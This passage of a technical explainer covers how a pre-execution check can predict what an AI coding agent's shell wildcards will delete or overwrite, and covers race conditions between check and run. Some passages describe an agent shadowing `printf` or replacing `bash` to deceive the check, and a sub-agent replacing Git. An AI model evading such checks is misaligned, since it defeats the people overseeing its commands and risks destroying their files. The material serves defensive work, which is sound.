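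Proulx also retold the story behind a similar protection in Solaris, another Unix system. A script had run `rm -rf $1/$2` with both variables unset, which left only `/`. The protection stops that command, but it wouldn't help if the script had ended its path with a star. kompas.wasmer.app's *since when do the posix and gnu rm not delete* gives the example of `rm -rf -- "$diretcory"/*`, where the misspelled variable is empty, so the pattern becomes `/*`. A stray space can also produce `/*`. If `dir` holds `foo` followed by a space, field splitting turns the unquoted `$dir/*` into `foo` and `/*`.

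Much the same thing happens with file systems mounted inside a directory. GNU gives the example of a build directory that contains a miniature system with the machine's real `/home` mounted inside it. `rm -rf buildroot` would delete the users' files along with the build. Adding `--one-file-system` makes `rm` skip any directory that is on a different file system from the argument that contains it, which protects `/home` if it has its own file system. But if the command ends in `buildroot/*`, the shell expands the wildcard and `buildroot/home` becomes a separate argument. `rm` then deletes the files in it, because they are on the same file system as that argument. `--preserve-root=all` prevents this by rejecting any argument on a different file system from its parent directory.

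### Names that look like flags

A program can treat a file name that begins with a hyphen as a flag. FreeBSD Forums' *mv insane behavior* describes how `rm -i *`, run in a directory containing a file named `-Rf`, deletes the other files and subdirectories without asking. Openwall (2024) reports a test of many shells in which none put `./` before matched names by default, so whoever writes the command has to prevent the problem with `rm -- *` or `rm ./*`.

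### What a check has to record

A count of matches can't distinguish the cases above. `mv a b c` and `mv a b old` both have three operands, but the first fails and the second moves two files. A check needs the ordered argument list, along with the role that the program will give each argument. It also needs any redirection targets, which are outside that list. If an agent proposes `mv -v * > moves.txt` in the example directory, the record would look like this:

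| Word after expansion | Role |
|---|---|
| `-v` | flag, prints each move |
| `app.log` `app.log.1` `build.tmp` `notes.txt` | files to move |
| `old` | destination directory |
| `moves.txt` | redirection target, which Bash creates or empties |

The check can use the roles to work out which other paths to examine. Here it should look inside `old` for files with the same names as the four sources, because `mv` would replace those files. For `rm -r *`, it would have to list everything inside `old`.

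To assign these roles, the check needs two kinds of information that the match list doesn't contain. The first is whether each name is a file or a directory, which determines whether `old` is a destination or causes an error. The second is the program's own rules, including options such as `-t` that move the destination to a different place in the command. Without those rules, the check can still expand the pattern correctly, but it can't determine which of the files the program will only read and which it will overwrite.

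## How can a check expand a wildcard without running the command?

A check can work out the argument list for `rm *.tmp` without starting `rm`, because the shell expands the wildcard before it runs the command. The check has to perform the same expansions as the shell, under the same settings, and stop before any expansion that would run code. For example, the shell gets the arguments for `rm $(./list-old.sh)` by running a script, so a check that expanded them would run part of the command before anyone had approved it.

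### The procedure

1. Parse the command with a parser for the shell that will run it, with extglob set as it is in that shell.
2. Look inside every word, including redirection targets, for anything that runs code. This means command substitution, written `$(...)` or with backquotes, and process substitution, written `<(...)` or `>(...)`, which runs a command and puts a path connected to it into the argument list. If a word contains either, stop and return "cannot tell".
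3. Fix the working directory, the shell's version, its option settings and the locale.
4. Expand braces, `~` and plain variables, and split fields, keeping track of which characters the command's writer had quoted.
5. Find the words that still contain an unquoted pattern, and replace each with its match list.
6. Apply the shell's rule for patterns that matched nothing, remove the quotes, and return the ordered argument list.

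If any step fails, the check should also return "cannot tell". It must not return an empty list, because that is also the result for a command with nothing to delete.

Step 2 needs a list of expansions to accept, because a list of ones to refuse is hard to complete. `${x:=old}` assigns a value to `x` and `$((n++))` adds one to `n`, so expanding either changes the session. In Bash, `${x@P}` treats the value of `x` as prompt text and runs any command substitution in it. Arithmetic on a plain variable can also run a command if the variable's value contains a command substitution inside an array subscript. Literal text, quotes, `~` and ordinary variables such as `$dir` are safe to expand. `$RANDOM` looks like an ordinary variable but gives a new number each time it is read, so the command would get a different number from the check.

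Step 5 comes after variable expansion because a variable can hold a pattern. It must also use the shell's own definition of a pattern. In the Bash source file *pathexp.c*, an opening bracket counts as part of a pattern only if a closing bracket follows it in the same word with no slash between them. The `[` in `[ -f notes.txt ]`, the shell's usual way of testing for a file, is not a pattern because the `]` is a separate word.

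Here is `rm *.tmp` in the example directory, under Bash's defaults and then with dotglob on:

| Step | dotglob off | dotglob on |
|---|---|---|
| Parse | command `rm`, one argument, unquoted star | same |
| Look for code | none | none |
| Fix directory and settings | example directory, Bash defaults | same, plus dotglob |
| Expand variables and braces | no change | no change |
| Match seven names against `*.tmp` | `build.tmp` | `build.tmp` `.cache.tmp` |
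| Return | `rm` `build.tmp` | `rm` `build.tmp` `.cache.tmp` |

The check reads the same seven names both times, so it needs the setting it fixed at step 3 to predict that the command will delete a second file. The order of the two files depends on the locale. The plain C locale sorts by character code, which puts `.cache.tmp` first.

### Using a real shell

The most faithful way to do the matching is to have Bash do it, with a harmless command in place of the proposed one. `printf` is built into Bash and only prints its arguments:

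```
bash -O dotglob -c 'IFS=; printf "%s\0" $1' check '*.tmp'
```

`-O dotglob` turns the option on, and `+O dotglob` would turn it off. The word `check` is a label that fills `$0`, so the pattern becomes `$1`. Setting `IFS` to an empty string prevents field splitting, so a pattern containing a space isn't split. `\0` prints a NUL byte after each name. Since a Unix file name can't contain a NUL, the check can reliably separate the names even if one contains a space or a line break.

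Passing the pattern as an argument also keeps Bash from treating it as code. If the check pasted the agent's text into the command string, a word such as `*.tmp;./deploy.sh` would run a script. A user on the Zsh mailing list described the same problem with `eval`, which expands a pattern but also executes anything that isn't one. Characters quoted in the original command need a backslash before them in the argument, so `'*'*.tmp` becomes `\**.tmp`. The check should also remove `BASH_ENV` from the new shell's environment and set the options itself.

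For a persistent session, the check can send it an equivalent command wrapped in parentheses. Bash then runs the command in a copy of the shell with the session's settings, so the change to `IFS` doesn't affect the session itself.

Bash also has `compgen`, a built-in command that generates suggestions for tab completion. `compgen -G '*.tmp'` expands the pattern and prints the matches, according to GNU's *8.7 Programmable Completion Builtins*. The pattern needs quotes, as it does with `find -name`. If nothing matches, `compgen` prints nothing and returns a failure status. This makes it convenient for asking whether a pattern matches anything, but it doesn't always give the list that a command would receive:

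| Situation | `printf` with the pattern | `compgen -G` |
|---|---|---|
| dotglob or globstar on | follows the setting | follows the setting |
| `GLOBIGNORE` set | leaves out the ignored names | includes the ignored names |
| `set -f` on | prints the pattern unchanged | still expands it |
| no match, default settings | prints the pattern unchanged | prints nothing, returns failure |
| no match, nullglob on | prints a single NUL | prints nothing, returns failure |
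| no match, failglob on | error, prints nothing | prints nothing, returns failure |
| a name containing a line break | one name | looks like two names |

`compgen` ignores `GLOBIGNORE` because, in the Bash source, it uses a separate function that skips the filter. Listing too many names is usually the safer error, but not always. Suppose nullglob is on, `GLOBIGNORE` is `*.txt`, and an agent proposes `find *.txt -mtime +30 -delete`. `compgen -G '*.txt'` reports `notes.txt`, so the command appears to concern one file. When the command runs, the filter removes that match, nullglob removes the pattern, and `find`, with no path given, searches the whole current directory.

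`compgen` also accepts a word after its options, which normally limits the results to completions that begin with it. With `-G` the word has no effect, so `compgen -G '*' build` lists every visible name. A comment in *pcomplete.c*, the Free Software Foundation's source file for Bash's programmable completion, leaves open whether the word should have an effect. The `-V` option solves the line-break problem by storing the matches in an array instead of printing them, but it requires Bash 5.3 or later. Some copies of Bash lack `compgen` because they were compiled without programmable completion. `printf` is the better choice for a check that needs the argument list.

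### Using a library that understands shell commands

A check can use a real shell to match the pattern, but it needs a parser to determine which words are safe to expand. Some parsing libraries also include code for expansion.

sh-expand is a Python library that expands the words of a parsed shell command. It came out of work on PaSh, a system that speeds up shell scripts by running parts of them in parallel. PyPI's *sh-expand* describes two implementations, each of which either expands a word, leaves it as it is or raises an `ExpansionError`:

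- `expand.py` does the work in Python. It handles simple, safe words, using a parser taken from dash that separates out the variables and substitutions within each word. It doesn't support syntax that only Bash has.
- `bash_expand.py` keeps a Bash process that holds the current shell state, and passes it safe words in an `echo` command. Its parser, taken from Bash, doesn't break words into parts. The library therefore looks for characters that might be unsafe, and refuses some words that are harmless.

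sh-expand treats simple variables as safe and process substitutions as unsafe. It also rejects assignments because PaSh can't run them in parallel. A pre-execution check built on sh-expand would therefore return "cannot tell" for `f=*.tmp`, although the assignment deletes nothing. Unnecessary refusals like this don't put files at risk, but a person has to answer a question each time. A check that copies the `echo` design should instead use `printf` to separate filenames with NULs, because `echo` prints one file called `build 2.tmp` the same way as two files called `build` and `2.tmp`.

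The Go package `mvdan.cc/sh/v3/expand` does the whole expansion, including the matching, inside the check's own process. In *expand.go* (Martí, 2017), the caller supplies the function that reads directories through a field called `ReadDir2`. If the caller leaves this field empty, the package doesn't expand patterns. The caller can fill it with Go's ordinary directory reader, or with one that records which directories it has read, stops after a given number of names or refuses certain paths. The package takes the working directory from the `PWD` variable in the environment that the caller supplies, so a check must set `PWD` to the command's directory, not its own.

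If the caller supplies no function in the field for command substitutions, the package returns an error when it finds one, as step 2 requires. In the source from before version 3.13, the package calls the function for process substitutions without testing whether the caller supplied one, so a missing function crashes the program. A check should therefore supply a process substitution function that always returns an error.

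`Fields` returns the argument list, while `Literal` returns a single string and never matches file names, even if the caller supplies a directory reader. A wrapper in the coding agent Crush, shown in git.secluded.site's *expand.go*, supplies a reader and turns on globstar but then calls `Literal`. That is enough for its stated purpose of expanding `~` and variables, but a check that copied it would get `*.tmp` back unchanged.

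The package has option fields for globstar, nocaseglob and nullglob. Version 3.13.0, released in March 2026, added dotglob and extglob, according to NewReleases' *github mvdan/sh v3.13.0*. An issue on GitHub shows that the project's own shell had earlier rejected `shopt -s dotglob` as an invalid option, but the underlying package gave no such warning. With an older version, a check that detected dotglob was on would have had no field to set for it, and would have predicted that `rm *.tmp` deletes only `build.tmp`. The documentation of a recent copy, pkg.go.dev's *expand* (2026), lists no field for failglob, `GLOBIGNORE` or `GLOBSORT`. The check has to apply those rules itself or return "cannot tell" when they are in force.

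Reading the older source turns up other differences from Bash:

- It removes backslashes before it looks for wildcards. In `rm \*.tmp` the star is a literal character, but the package treats it as a pattern and predicts that the command will delete `build.tmp`.
- It doesn't sort the matches and relies on the order in which the directory reader returns them. Go's own reader sorts by character code, with capitals first. In a directory holding `app.log` and `Zeta.log`, Bash in an English locale expands `cp *.log` to `cp app.log Zeta.log`. The package predicts `cp Zeta.log app.log`, so the check would warn about the wrong file.
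- Under `**` it follows symbolic links to directories, which Bash stopped doing in version 4.3. A link that points back up the tree makes it list the same files again and again, until the operating system refuses to follow the path any further.
- Under `**` it also discards errors from the directory reader. If a check limits the search by having the reader return an error after ten thousand names, the package returns a shortened list as though it were complete. The reader has to record separately that it reached the limit.

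Some of this may have changed since, as the notes for 3.13.0 mention various fixes to pattern matching. Version 3.13.1, released in April 2026, fixed three new discrepancies found by testing against Bash 5.3, according to mvdan/sh's *Releases*. Other discrepancies are harder to remove. Go's regular expressions can't express "anything except", so the `!(...)` operator needs special treatment, as pkg.go.dev's *pattern* (2026) explains, and version 3.13.0 supports only simple uses of it. The project acknowledges in pkg.go.dev's *sh* (2026) that writing everything in Go limits how closely its interpreter can follow Bash. The parser is useful in any check written in Go, but leaving the matching to Bash is safer when the settings are unusual.

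### Using a general matching function

Many programming languages have a function that returns the files matching a pattern. Python's *glob* describes its module as "Unix style pathname pattern expansion", and C programs can call `glob(3)`, which *glob(7)* presents as the library version of what the shell does. These functions perform only step 5. They know nothing of quotes or variables, and their defaults differ from Bash's:

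| | Bash | Python `glob.glob` | C `glob(3)` on Linux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden files | left out unless dotglob is on | left out unless `include_hidden=True` | left out unless `GLOB_PERIOD` is given |
| Order | sorted by locale, or as `GLOBSORT` sets | no guaranteed order | sorted by locale, unless `GLOB_NOSORT` is given |
| No match | pattern unchanged, unless nullglob or failglob is on | empty list | `GLOB_NOMATCH` error, or the pattern if `GLOB_NOCHECK` is given |
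| `**` | like `*` unless globstar is on | like `*` unless `recursive=True` | like `*` |
| Letter case | distinguishes case unless nocaseglob is on | distinguishes case, except on Windows | distinguishes case |

Python added the `include_hidden` parameter in version 3.11, after andrei.avk (2021) proposed on Python's bug tracker that `glob.glob()` should be able to match hidden files as zsh does, and as Bash does under dotglob. A check that uses an earlier version can't easily reproduce the right-hand column of the worked example.

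In C, `GLOB_PERIOD` works like dotglob, except that it also lets `*` match `.` and `..`. `GLOB_NOCHECK` returns the pattern itself when nothing matches, as Bash does by default. The source comments for `glob(3)` in Google's Fuchsia operating system describe a flag called `GLOB_NOMAGIC`, which returns an unmatched word only if it has no wildcards, so an unmatched `*.bak` disappears while an ordinary name stays, as under nullglob. The same comments describe `GLOB_ALTDIRFUNC`, which lets the caller replace the functions that read directories, much like `ReadDir2` in Go.

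The pattern `[^a]*` can match opposite sets of files in Bash and Python. Bash treats it as equivalent to `[!a]*`, although *glob(7)* notes that POSIX leaves the meaning of `[^a]*` undefined. Python treats the `^` as an ordinary character, so it looks for names that begin with `^` or `a`. In the example directory, `rm -r [^a]*` deletes `build.tmp`, `notes.txt` and `old`. A check that uses Python's function predicts that the command will delete the two logs, which are the only visible files the command doesn't delete.

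A general wildcard function is good enough for a simple pattern in a new shell with default settings, provided the check sorts the results and applies Bash's rule for patterns that match nothing. For anything else, the check has to reproduce each of Bash's rules itself, and if it misses one, it produces a wrong list without an error.

### The prompt in zsh

Zsh has a built-in wildcard check that runs before the command does. At an interactive prompt, it asks for confirmation before running `rm *`. In *why does rm f ask me for confirmation on zsh*, user1934428 quotes the message as "sure you want to delete all the files in", followed by the directory. The message surprised that user because the command included `-f`, which tells `rm` not to ask. But the shell shows the message before `rm` starts, so `-f` has no effect on it. The option `RM_STAR_SILENT` turns the check off.

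According to a reply on the Zsh mailing list, zsh decides whether to ask for confirmation by checking the text of the command, before expanding the star. It checks whether the command is `rm` and `*` is one of its arguments. `rm somedir/*` also counts, and another user of the list reports that `rm **/*` does too. `rm *.tmp` doesn't, even if it matches every file in the directory. The reply was to somebody who wanted the same confirmation for `rm -rf ~`, which contains no star but deletes an entire home directory.

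Newer versions of zsh also include the number of files in the question. zsh gets this number by counting the names in the directory instead of expanding the pattern, and it leaves out hidden names unless `GLOB_DOTS`, its equivalent of dotglob, is on. It stops counting after 100 and then reports only that there are more than 100 files. This keeps the check fast even in an enormous directory, and a person deciding whether to delete everything hardly needs the exact number. A subdirectory counts as one file, however many files inside it `rm -r *` would delete.

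People can also answer such a question without reading it. Another zsh option, `RM_STAR_WAIT`, makes the shell wait ten seconds before it accepts an answer. The note that came with the option, quoted by zzapper (2005) in *rmstarwait doesn't work for me*, describes a friend of the note's writer who typed `rm *` in his home directory and pressed `y` by reflex. He also had `GLOB_DOTS` on, so the command deleted his hidden files too. Other systems have similar prompts, such as the one IBM's *Displaying deletion verification* (2014) describes for the `rmstar` setting. The zsh prompt doesn't protect an agent whose software runs commands through `zsh -c`, because the shell is then not interactive.

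### Costs and side effects

To expand a pattern, a check has to read every name in a directory, even if only one matches. For `*/*.tmp` it also reads every visible subdirectory, and for `**/*.tmp` with globstar on, it reads the whole visible tree. The shell repeats this work when the command runs. Expansion usually takes a fraction of a second in a project directory, but `/**` can take minutes. Some methods do extra work. The Go package reads `/var/cache` twice for the pattern `/var/cache/*`, once to confirm that the directory exists and once to match the names. If `GLOBSORT` sorts by size or time, Bash also looks up the attributes of every match.

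A check therefore needs a limit on time and on the number of names, and should return "cannot tell" when it reaches either. A very long list can also overstate the danger. `printf` can print any number of names because it is built into Bash, but the operating system limits the size of the argument list for a separate program such as `rm`. If the list is too long, `rm` doesn't start and deletes nothing.

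Reading a directory can hang the check or mount another file system. If a network file system's server has stopped responding, the read can hang until the server responds again, and on some systems nothing can interrupt it. The check should read directories in a separate process so that it can still give an answer if that process gets stuck. An automounted directory is mounted only when a program opens it, so expanding a pattern such as `/net/backup/*` can make the check contact another machine and mount its files before anyone has approved the command. A check that supplies its own directory-reading function can refuse such paths there, but one that uses Bash has to look for them in the pattern before expanding it.

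The check must also see the same files as the command. If the agent's commands run in a container and the check runs outside it, `/tmp` in the pattern `/tmp/*.log` refers to a different directory for each. Both directories may contain log files, so a wrong result could look plausible. The check should either expand the pattern inside the container or translate the paths, resolving symbolic links with absolute targets from the container's root.

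Missing permissions can shorten the list of matching files without producing an error. A file-matching routine in the Elvish shell, for example, skips any file that system policy prevents it from examining. A comment in Code Climate's copy of the source mentions a known case on macOS and suggests that the security systems of Linux and FreeBSD might do the same. A check with fewer permissions than the command could therefore miss a file that the command then deletes. Running the check as the same user, in the same container and under the same policy as the command removes this difference.

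A check that runs inside the agent's environment can be wrong because the agent may have changed that environment. An earlier command could have replaced the `bash` program in the container, or defined a shell function called `printf` that leaves out some names. Writing `builtin printf` bypasses such a function, but Bash also allows a function called `builtin`. If the check has to work even when the agent is trying to deceive it, it should read the container's directories with a program that the agent can't modify. The check then has to reproduce Bash's matching rules itself, and return "cannot tell" for any setting it can't confirm.

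## What happens when files change between the check and the run?

A match list describes a directory at one moment. Suppose a check expands `rm *.tmp` in the example directory, finds `build.tmp`, and prompts a person for approval. While the person reads the prompt, a test run in another window writes `results.tmp`. The person approves, the shell expands the pattern again, and `rm` deletes both files.

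This flaw is called time of check to time of use (TOCTOU). A program checks a fact and later acts on it, although the fact may have changed since. In their 2001 paper *RaceGuard*, Cowan, Beattie and colleagues wrote that attacks on such flaws were nearly as old as the study of computer security. They focused on temporary files. A program finds an unused file name and then creates a file with that name, but another program may have taken the name in between.

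Bishop and Dilger (1996), in *Checking for Race Conditions in File Accesses*, explained that the link between a name and the object it stands for can change, so a program that uses the same path twice may reach two different files. Wei and Pu (2005), in *TOCTTOU Vulnerabilities in UNIX-Style File Systems*, listed 224 pairs of file-system calls that an attacker might exploit by making a change between the two calls. Using their monitoring tools, they found new flaws in everyday programs, including the package installer `rpm` and the text editor `vi`.

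For a wildcard, the check window is the time between when the check reads the directory and when the command uses it. The shell expands the wildcard during this window, and a new `.tmp` file is added to the argument list only if it appears before the expansion. If another file replaces `build.tmp`, however, `rm` can delete the replacement even if the swap happens after the expansion, as long as `rm` hasn't yet reached that name.

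### Where the changes come from

Builds create and delete temporary files in bursts. Log rotation, a scheduled job that keeps logs from growing without limit, renames `app.log` to `app.log.1` and starts an empty `app.log`. Many editors save by writing a new copy under a temporary name and renaming it over the original, so every save puts a different file at the same path. None of these programs waits for a pre-execution check to finish. (The proposed command line can also change the directory itself, as in `make; rm *.tmp`.)

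When several agents work in one directory tree, another agent can also change files between the check and the run. A common precaution is to give each agent its own set of files to change. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a case where this isn't enough. One agent has a list of three wrong settings to correct. Before it finishes, a second agent reads one of the wrong values and copies it into a new component, which isn't on the first agent's list. Wildcards have a similar weakness, because they can match files that another agent is responsible for.

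The system in *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) puts all its agents in one workspace and requires only that the files an agent has read stay unchanged while it reasons. For a wildcard, this condition must also cover the directory's list of names, because a new file such as `results.tmp` changes that list without changing any existing file.

The program a command runs can also change. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) describes a case in which one sub-agent replaced the system's Git executable, and later commands in the same environment ran the modified version. If an agent replaced `rm` in this way, a correct match list would no longer be enough to predict what the command does.

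Waiting for a person's approval can stretch the time between the check and the run from milliseconds to minutes. A standing approval, which lets a matching command run again without asking, can stretch it to weeks. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, measured a related effect in 20 public code repositories. In each, he picked a file that somebody might approve, such as a deployment script, and traced the other files that a run would read. Of the 542 commits (recorded sets of changes) that altered any of these files, 296 (54.6%) left the approved file untouched. All of them were ordinary development. Similarly, the command `rm *.tmp` can stay the same while the files it matches change. The 54.6% isn't a rate for wildcards, though, because Hossen counted files that a run reads, and repositories usually leave temporary files out.

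### Added, removed, renamed or replaced

Many changes in a directory don't matter to a given command. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, state the condition for harm formally. They studied agents that operate web browsers, but the condition fits wildcards too. Let *s*c be the state at the time of the check, *s*u the state at the time of use, and Bind(*a*, *s*) the target that action *a* reaches in state *s*. The flaw occurs when

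*s*c ≠ *s*u and Bind(*a*, *s*c) ≠ Bind(*a*, *s*u).

If a build adds `results.txt`, the directory's state changes but `rm *.tmp` still has the same target. If the build adds `results.tmp`, the command will target that file too. The table shows what happens to `rm *.tmp` under Bash's defaults after a check has listed `build.tmp` as the only match.

| Another program... | before the shell expands the pattern | after the shell expands it |
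|---|---|---|
| adds `results.tmp` | `rm` deletes a file that wasn't on the list | the new file survives |
| removes `build.tmp` | nothing matches, `rm` reports an error | `rm` reports a missing file |
| renames `build.tmp` to `build.old` | nothing matches, the file survives | `rm` reports a missing file, the file survives |
| renames `notes.txt` to `notes.tmp` | `rm` deletes a file that wasn't on the list | the file survives |
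| puts a new file at `build.tmp` | `rm` deletes the new file | `rm` deletes the new file |

The most obvious danger is a new file that matches the pattern, because the command will act on it even though the check didn't list it. Renaming an existing file can have the same effect. For example, if `notes.txt` is renamed `notes.tmp` after the check, it will match `*.tmp` when the command runs.

If a file is removed after the check, the prediction usually includes more files than the command will touch. This is harmless for `rm`, but not for commands whose meaning depends on the number of matches. In a directory with three files, `a`, `b` and `c`, a check might allow `mv *` because `mv a b c` fails when `c` isn't a directory. If another program then deletes `c`, the command becomes `mv a b`, which overwrites `b`. The earlier `find *.bak -mtime +30 -delete` is worse under nullglob, because it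 searches the whole current directory if the last backup disappears between the check and the run.

Replacing a file with another of the same name is the hardest change to notice because the list of matches stays the same. Suppose log rotation keeps one old log, and an agent proposes `rm app.log.?` to delete last week's. The check lists `app.log.1`, and a person looks at that file and approves. Before the command runs, the rotation job discards last week's log and renames the current one to `app.log.1`. The shell expands the pattern to the name the person approved, but that name now refers to this week's log, which `rm` deletes. Expanding the pattern a second time and comparing the names would not reveal the change.

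A program can also write new contents into an existing file without renaming or replacing it. If a test run saves its only results in `build.tmp` after the deletion is approved, the command will delete data that the approval didn't cover.

The same thing can happen to a directory in the path. Many servers keep each release of a program in its own directory and mark the release in use with `current`, a symbolic link (a file that points to another path). If a deployment points the link to a new release between the check and the run, `/srv/current/*.tmp` refers to a different directory. Every name on the match list may exist in both directories.

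### The shell's own reading isn't a snapshot

To expand a wildcard, Bash opens the directory and reads its entries one at a time with the `readdir` function. According to The Open Group's *readdir, readdir_r*, POSIX doesn't specify whether `readdir` returns an entry for a file that was added or removed after the directory was opened. The standard's developers considered using an error or signal to warn a program that an open directory had changed, but rejected the idea.

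POSIX has a slightly stricter rule for a newer function that returns directory entries in batches. The Open Group's *posix_getdents* requires a single call to reflect either all of a simultaneous change or none of it, but the guarantee doesn't extend across multiple calls.

If another process renames a file while `readdir` is listing its directory, POSIX allows the listing to include the old name, the new name, both or neither. Ts'o (2004) explained this in *Re: readdir loses renamed files*, after a programmer complained that messages in a large mail directory briefly vanished because `readdir` returned neither name of a file that had just been renamed. To show how both names can appear, he described a simple file system that stores entries in a row. If `readdir` has already returned a short name near the start, and another program changes it to a long name that doesn't fit there, the file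 system puts the new entry at the end, where `readdir` returns the file again under its new name. To prevent missing and duplicate names, the kernel (the core of the operating system) would have to copy the whole directory into memory for each reader. That would slow down every other program, and a few processes could exhaust the memory by starting to read and then stopping.

POSIX doesn't specify whether a directory listing includes files created after the directory was opened, and file systems differ. Johnson (2023), in *Possible readdir regression with BTRFS*, opened an empty directory, created two files in it and then read the names. The program printed both names on ext4, a common Linux file system, but only one on btrfs. The behaviour can also change with a kernel update. When somebody reported that Linux had stopped listing files created after the directory was opened, Wilcox (2024)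 replied on the kernel mailing list that the test relied on something POSIX doesn't promise.

If a name is missing from the shell's list, `rm` leaves that file in place. A missing name is dangerous when a program treats it as a reason to delete. Evangelos Foutras of Arch Linux described such a case in Johnson's thread. Other servers kept copies of Arch's package files using `rsync`, which can delete files from a copy when they are missing from the original. Three or four times a day, `rsync` on some of these servers deleted index files that still existed on the original. Arch's scripts often updated those files by renaming new versions over them.

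Filipe Manana, a btrfs developer, gave an explanation that he called partly speculative. btrfs gives every new or renamed entry a higher number, and a program reading a directory stops at the highest number that existed when it opened the directory. The program can therefore miss a file renamed during the read, because the file's old entry is gone and its new number is above the limit. The limit was deliberate, because btrfs had previously added entries changed during a read to the end of that read, which might then never finish, as Landley (2023) had reported. Manana advised against running `rsync` during the renames.

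The list of matching files is more prone to errors when a pattern covers several directories. To expand `*/*.tmp`, Bash reads the subdirectories one after another. If a program moves a file from a subdirectory Bash hasn't read yet into one it has already read, the file is missing from the list. A move in the opposite direction can put the file on the list twice, under its old and new paths.

A recursive deletion such as `rm -r old` reads the directory's contents after the shell's expansion, so it can delete a file that a build adds to `old` between the two steps. If the build adds the file after `rm` has finished reading, the file survives and `rm` can't remove the directory because it isn't empty.

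A program that deletes files while reading a directory can miss some of them, leaving behind files that a check expected it to delete. Felker (2019), writing about the C library musl, investigated a loop that deleted each file as soon as `readdir` returned its name. On some network shares, the loop skipped files when the library fetched names in small batches. Felker argued that POSIX doesn't allow one deletion to hide other files. Florian Weimer had pointed out that many file systems lack the data structures to prevent such skips, and that a program emptying a directory can reread it until nothing is left.

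### How quickly does a list go out of date?

A simple model gives a sense of scale. Assume that new matches arrive at random, independently of each other and of the check, at a constant average rate of *r* per second. Divide a check window of *t* seconds into *n* short slices, each with a chance of *rt*/*n* of bringing a new match. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *rt*/*n*)^*n*, which approaches e^(−*rt*) as the slices get shorter. The chance that the list is out of date is therefore

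1 − e^(−*rt*).

| New matches arrive on average every | 50 ms window | 10 s window | 40 s window | 1 hour window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.5% | 63% | 98% | almost 100% |
| 10 minutes | 0.008% | 1.7% | 6.4% | 99.8% |
| 1 hour | 0.001% | 0.3% | 1.1% | 63% |

If a new match appears every 10 seconds on average and the command runs 50 milliseconds after the check, the list of files will be wrong about once in 200 runs. If a person takes 40 seconds to approve the command, the list is almost certainly out of date, and `rm` will delete four unlisted files on average (*rt* = 4). In a directory that gains one match an hour, even a 40-second wait rarely matters. The risk therefore depends as much on how often the directory changes as on the delay between the check and the run.

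The weakest assumption is that files arrive independently. A build might write forty files at once, every 400 seconds on average. That averages one file every 10 seconds, but the chance of a burst during a 40-second window is only 9.5%. If one occurs, the list omits forty files instead of a few. The rate also varies, and an agent is likely to propose `rm *.tmp` around the time of a build, when new files are most frequent. The formula counts only new matches, but if replacements happen independently at their own rate, adding that rate to *r* accounts for both.

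### What have researchers measured in agents?

Lilienthal and Hong (2025) describe *Mind the Gap* as the first study of TOCTOU in agents built on language models. They looked at the time between two of an agent's own actions, such as reading a calendar and then booking a meeting in a free slot. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, uses 66 tasks from AgentDojo, an existing test environment with a simulated bank, Slack workspace, travel service and office. Each task has at least two actions, since the flaw can't occur with only one. They examined the correct sequence of actions for each task by hand and judged that in 56 of the 66, a later action relied on something that could have changed.

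They tested three countermeasures with the model GPT-4o:

- *Prompt rewriting* rephrases the user's request to discourage plans that check first and act later. The number of vulnerable plans fell from 55 to 53.
- *State integrity monitoring* uses a list of risky pairs of actions, which GPT-4o drew up from the tool descriptions, and stops the agent before it completes one. It caught 25% of the vulnerable cases in AgentDojo's own sequences, and 14% in the sequences that the agent planned.
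- *Tool fusing* merges a risky pair into one action, so the model doesn't have to reason in between. In the Slack tasks, this cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07.

With all three in place, the share of executed runs containing the flaw fell from 12% to 8%, and the gap between check and run shrank from 1.77 seconds to 0.08. The percentages are hard to reconcile with 55 vulnerable plans out of 66. They may count only what the monitor caught, since 14% of 55 is about eight, which is 12% of 66. If so, the improvement is about three tasks.

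None of this work tested wildcards, and the percentages are little help in estimating how often `rm *.tmp` would delete an unlisted file. Lilienthal and Hong labelled what could go wrong but changed nothing during the runs. The timing result is more applicable to wildcards. Most of the gap was the model's thinking time, and a pre-execution check that calls a language model after reading the directory adds the same kind of delay. If a new matching file appears every 10 seconds on average, a gap of 1.77 seconds gives a 16% chance that the list is outdated, compared with 0.8% for a gap of 0.08 seconds.

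Later work hasn't filled the gap for shell commands. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, sorted 39 papers by main subject and found two on TOCTOU, *Mind the Gap* and the browser study by Jiang and colleagues. The browser study did change pages during the runs. It tested ten open-source agents on nine constructed pages and five real websites, and every agent failed on at least one kind of change. Agents that clicked at screen coordinates hit whatever had moved there. Agents that selected a page element by its identity mostly avoided this, but they still failed when the element's contents changed, as when a price rose from $500 to $700 after the agent had decided to buy. Using a literal file name has the same limitation, because the command won't pick up new matches but will still act on a different file that has taken that name.

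In one of these agents, checking for page changes just before each action cut the window from about 10 seconds to 0.13 seconds and prevented every failure in the 14 cases. A warning in the agent's instructions made no measurable difference.

The risk grows when several agents share the same data. In an experiment in *Atomix* (2026), four agents made an average of 3 conflicting updates per run and eight agents made 7, even with a lock around each call. The lock didn't help because each agent released it between reading and writing. Both figures are one less than the number of agents, which suggests the test was designed to make nearly every agent collide. It shows that such locks fail, but not how often agents collide in ordinary work.

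### Accidents and deliberate races

The model above assumes that files change at times unrelated to the check, as they do during builds and log rotation. An attacker can choose when to change a file, so the formula no longer applies. The attacker can also keep trying. If a single attempt works 1% of the time, a hundred attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. A failure rate that is tolerable for accidents may therefore be far too high for a directory where an untrusted program can write. That program might belong to another user of the machine or come from a package the agent recently installed.

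A short window still makes an attack harder. Jiang and colleagues argue that their remaining 0.13 seconds would be difficult to exploit because the window opens when the model finishes planning, a moment an outsider can't observe or predict. This argument doesn't apply while a person is deciding whether to approve a command, because the window is then long enough that an attacker doesn't need precise timing. Under a standing approval, timing hardly matters. The attacker in Hossen's analysis needs only an ordinary contributor's permission to edit a file that the approval doesn't cover. Even a fast check has to tie its approval to the files it examined to prevent this attack.

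## How can a check handle a wildcard that comes after other commands?

Bash expands the wildcards in a command only when it reaches that command. Earlier commands in the same line or script can change the directory's contents, the working directory or the shell's settings before Bash expands a later wildcard. A check that expands every pattern before the first command runs can therefore get the later matches wrong, even if no other program changes the directory.

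Suppose an agent has downloaded an archive called `data.tar` into the example directory and proposes this line:

```
tar xf data.tar; rm *.tmp
```

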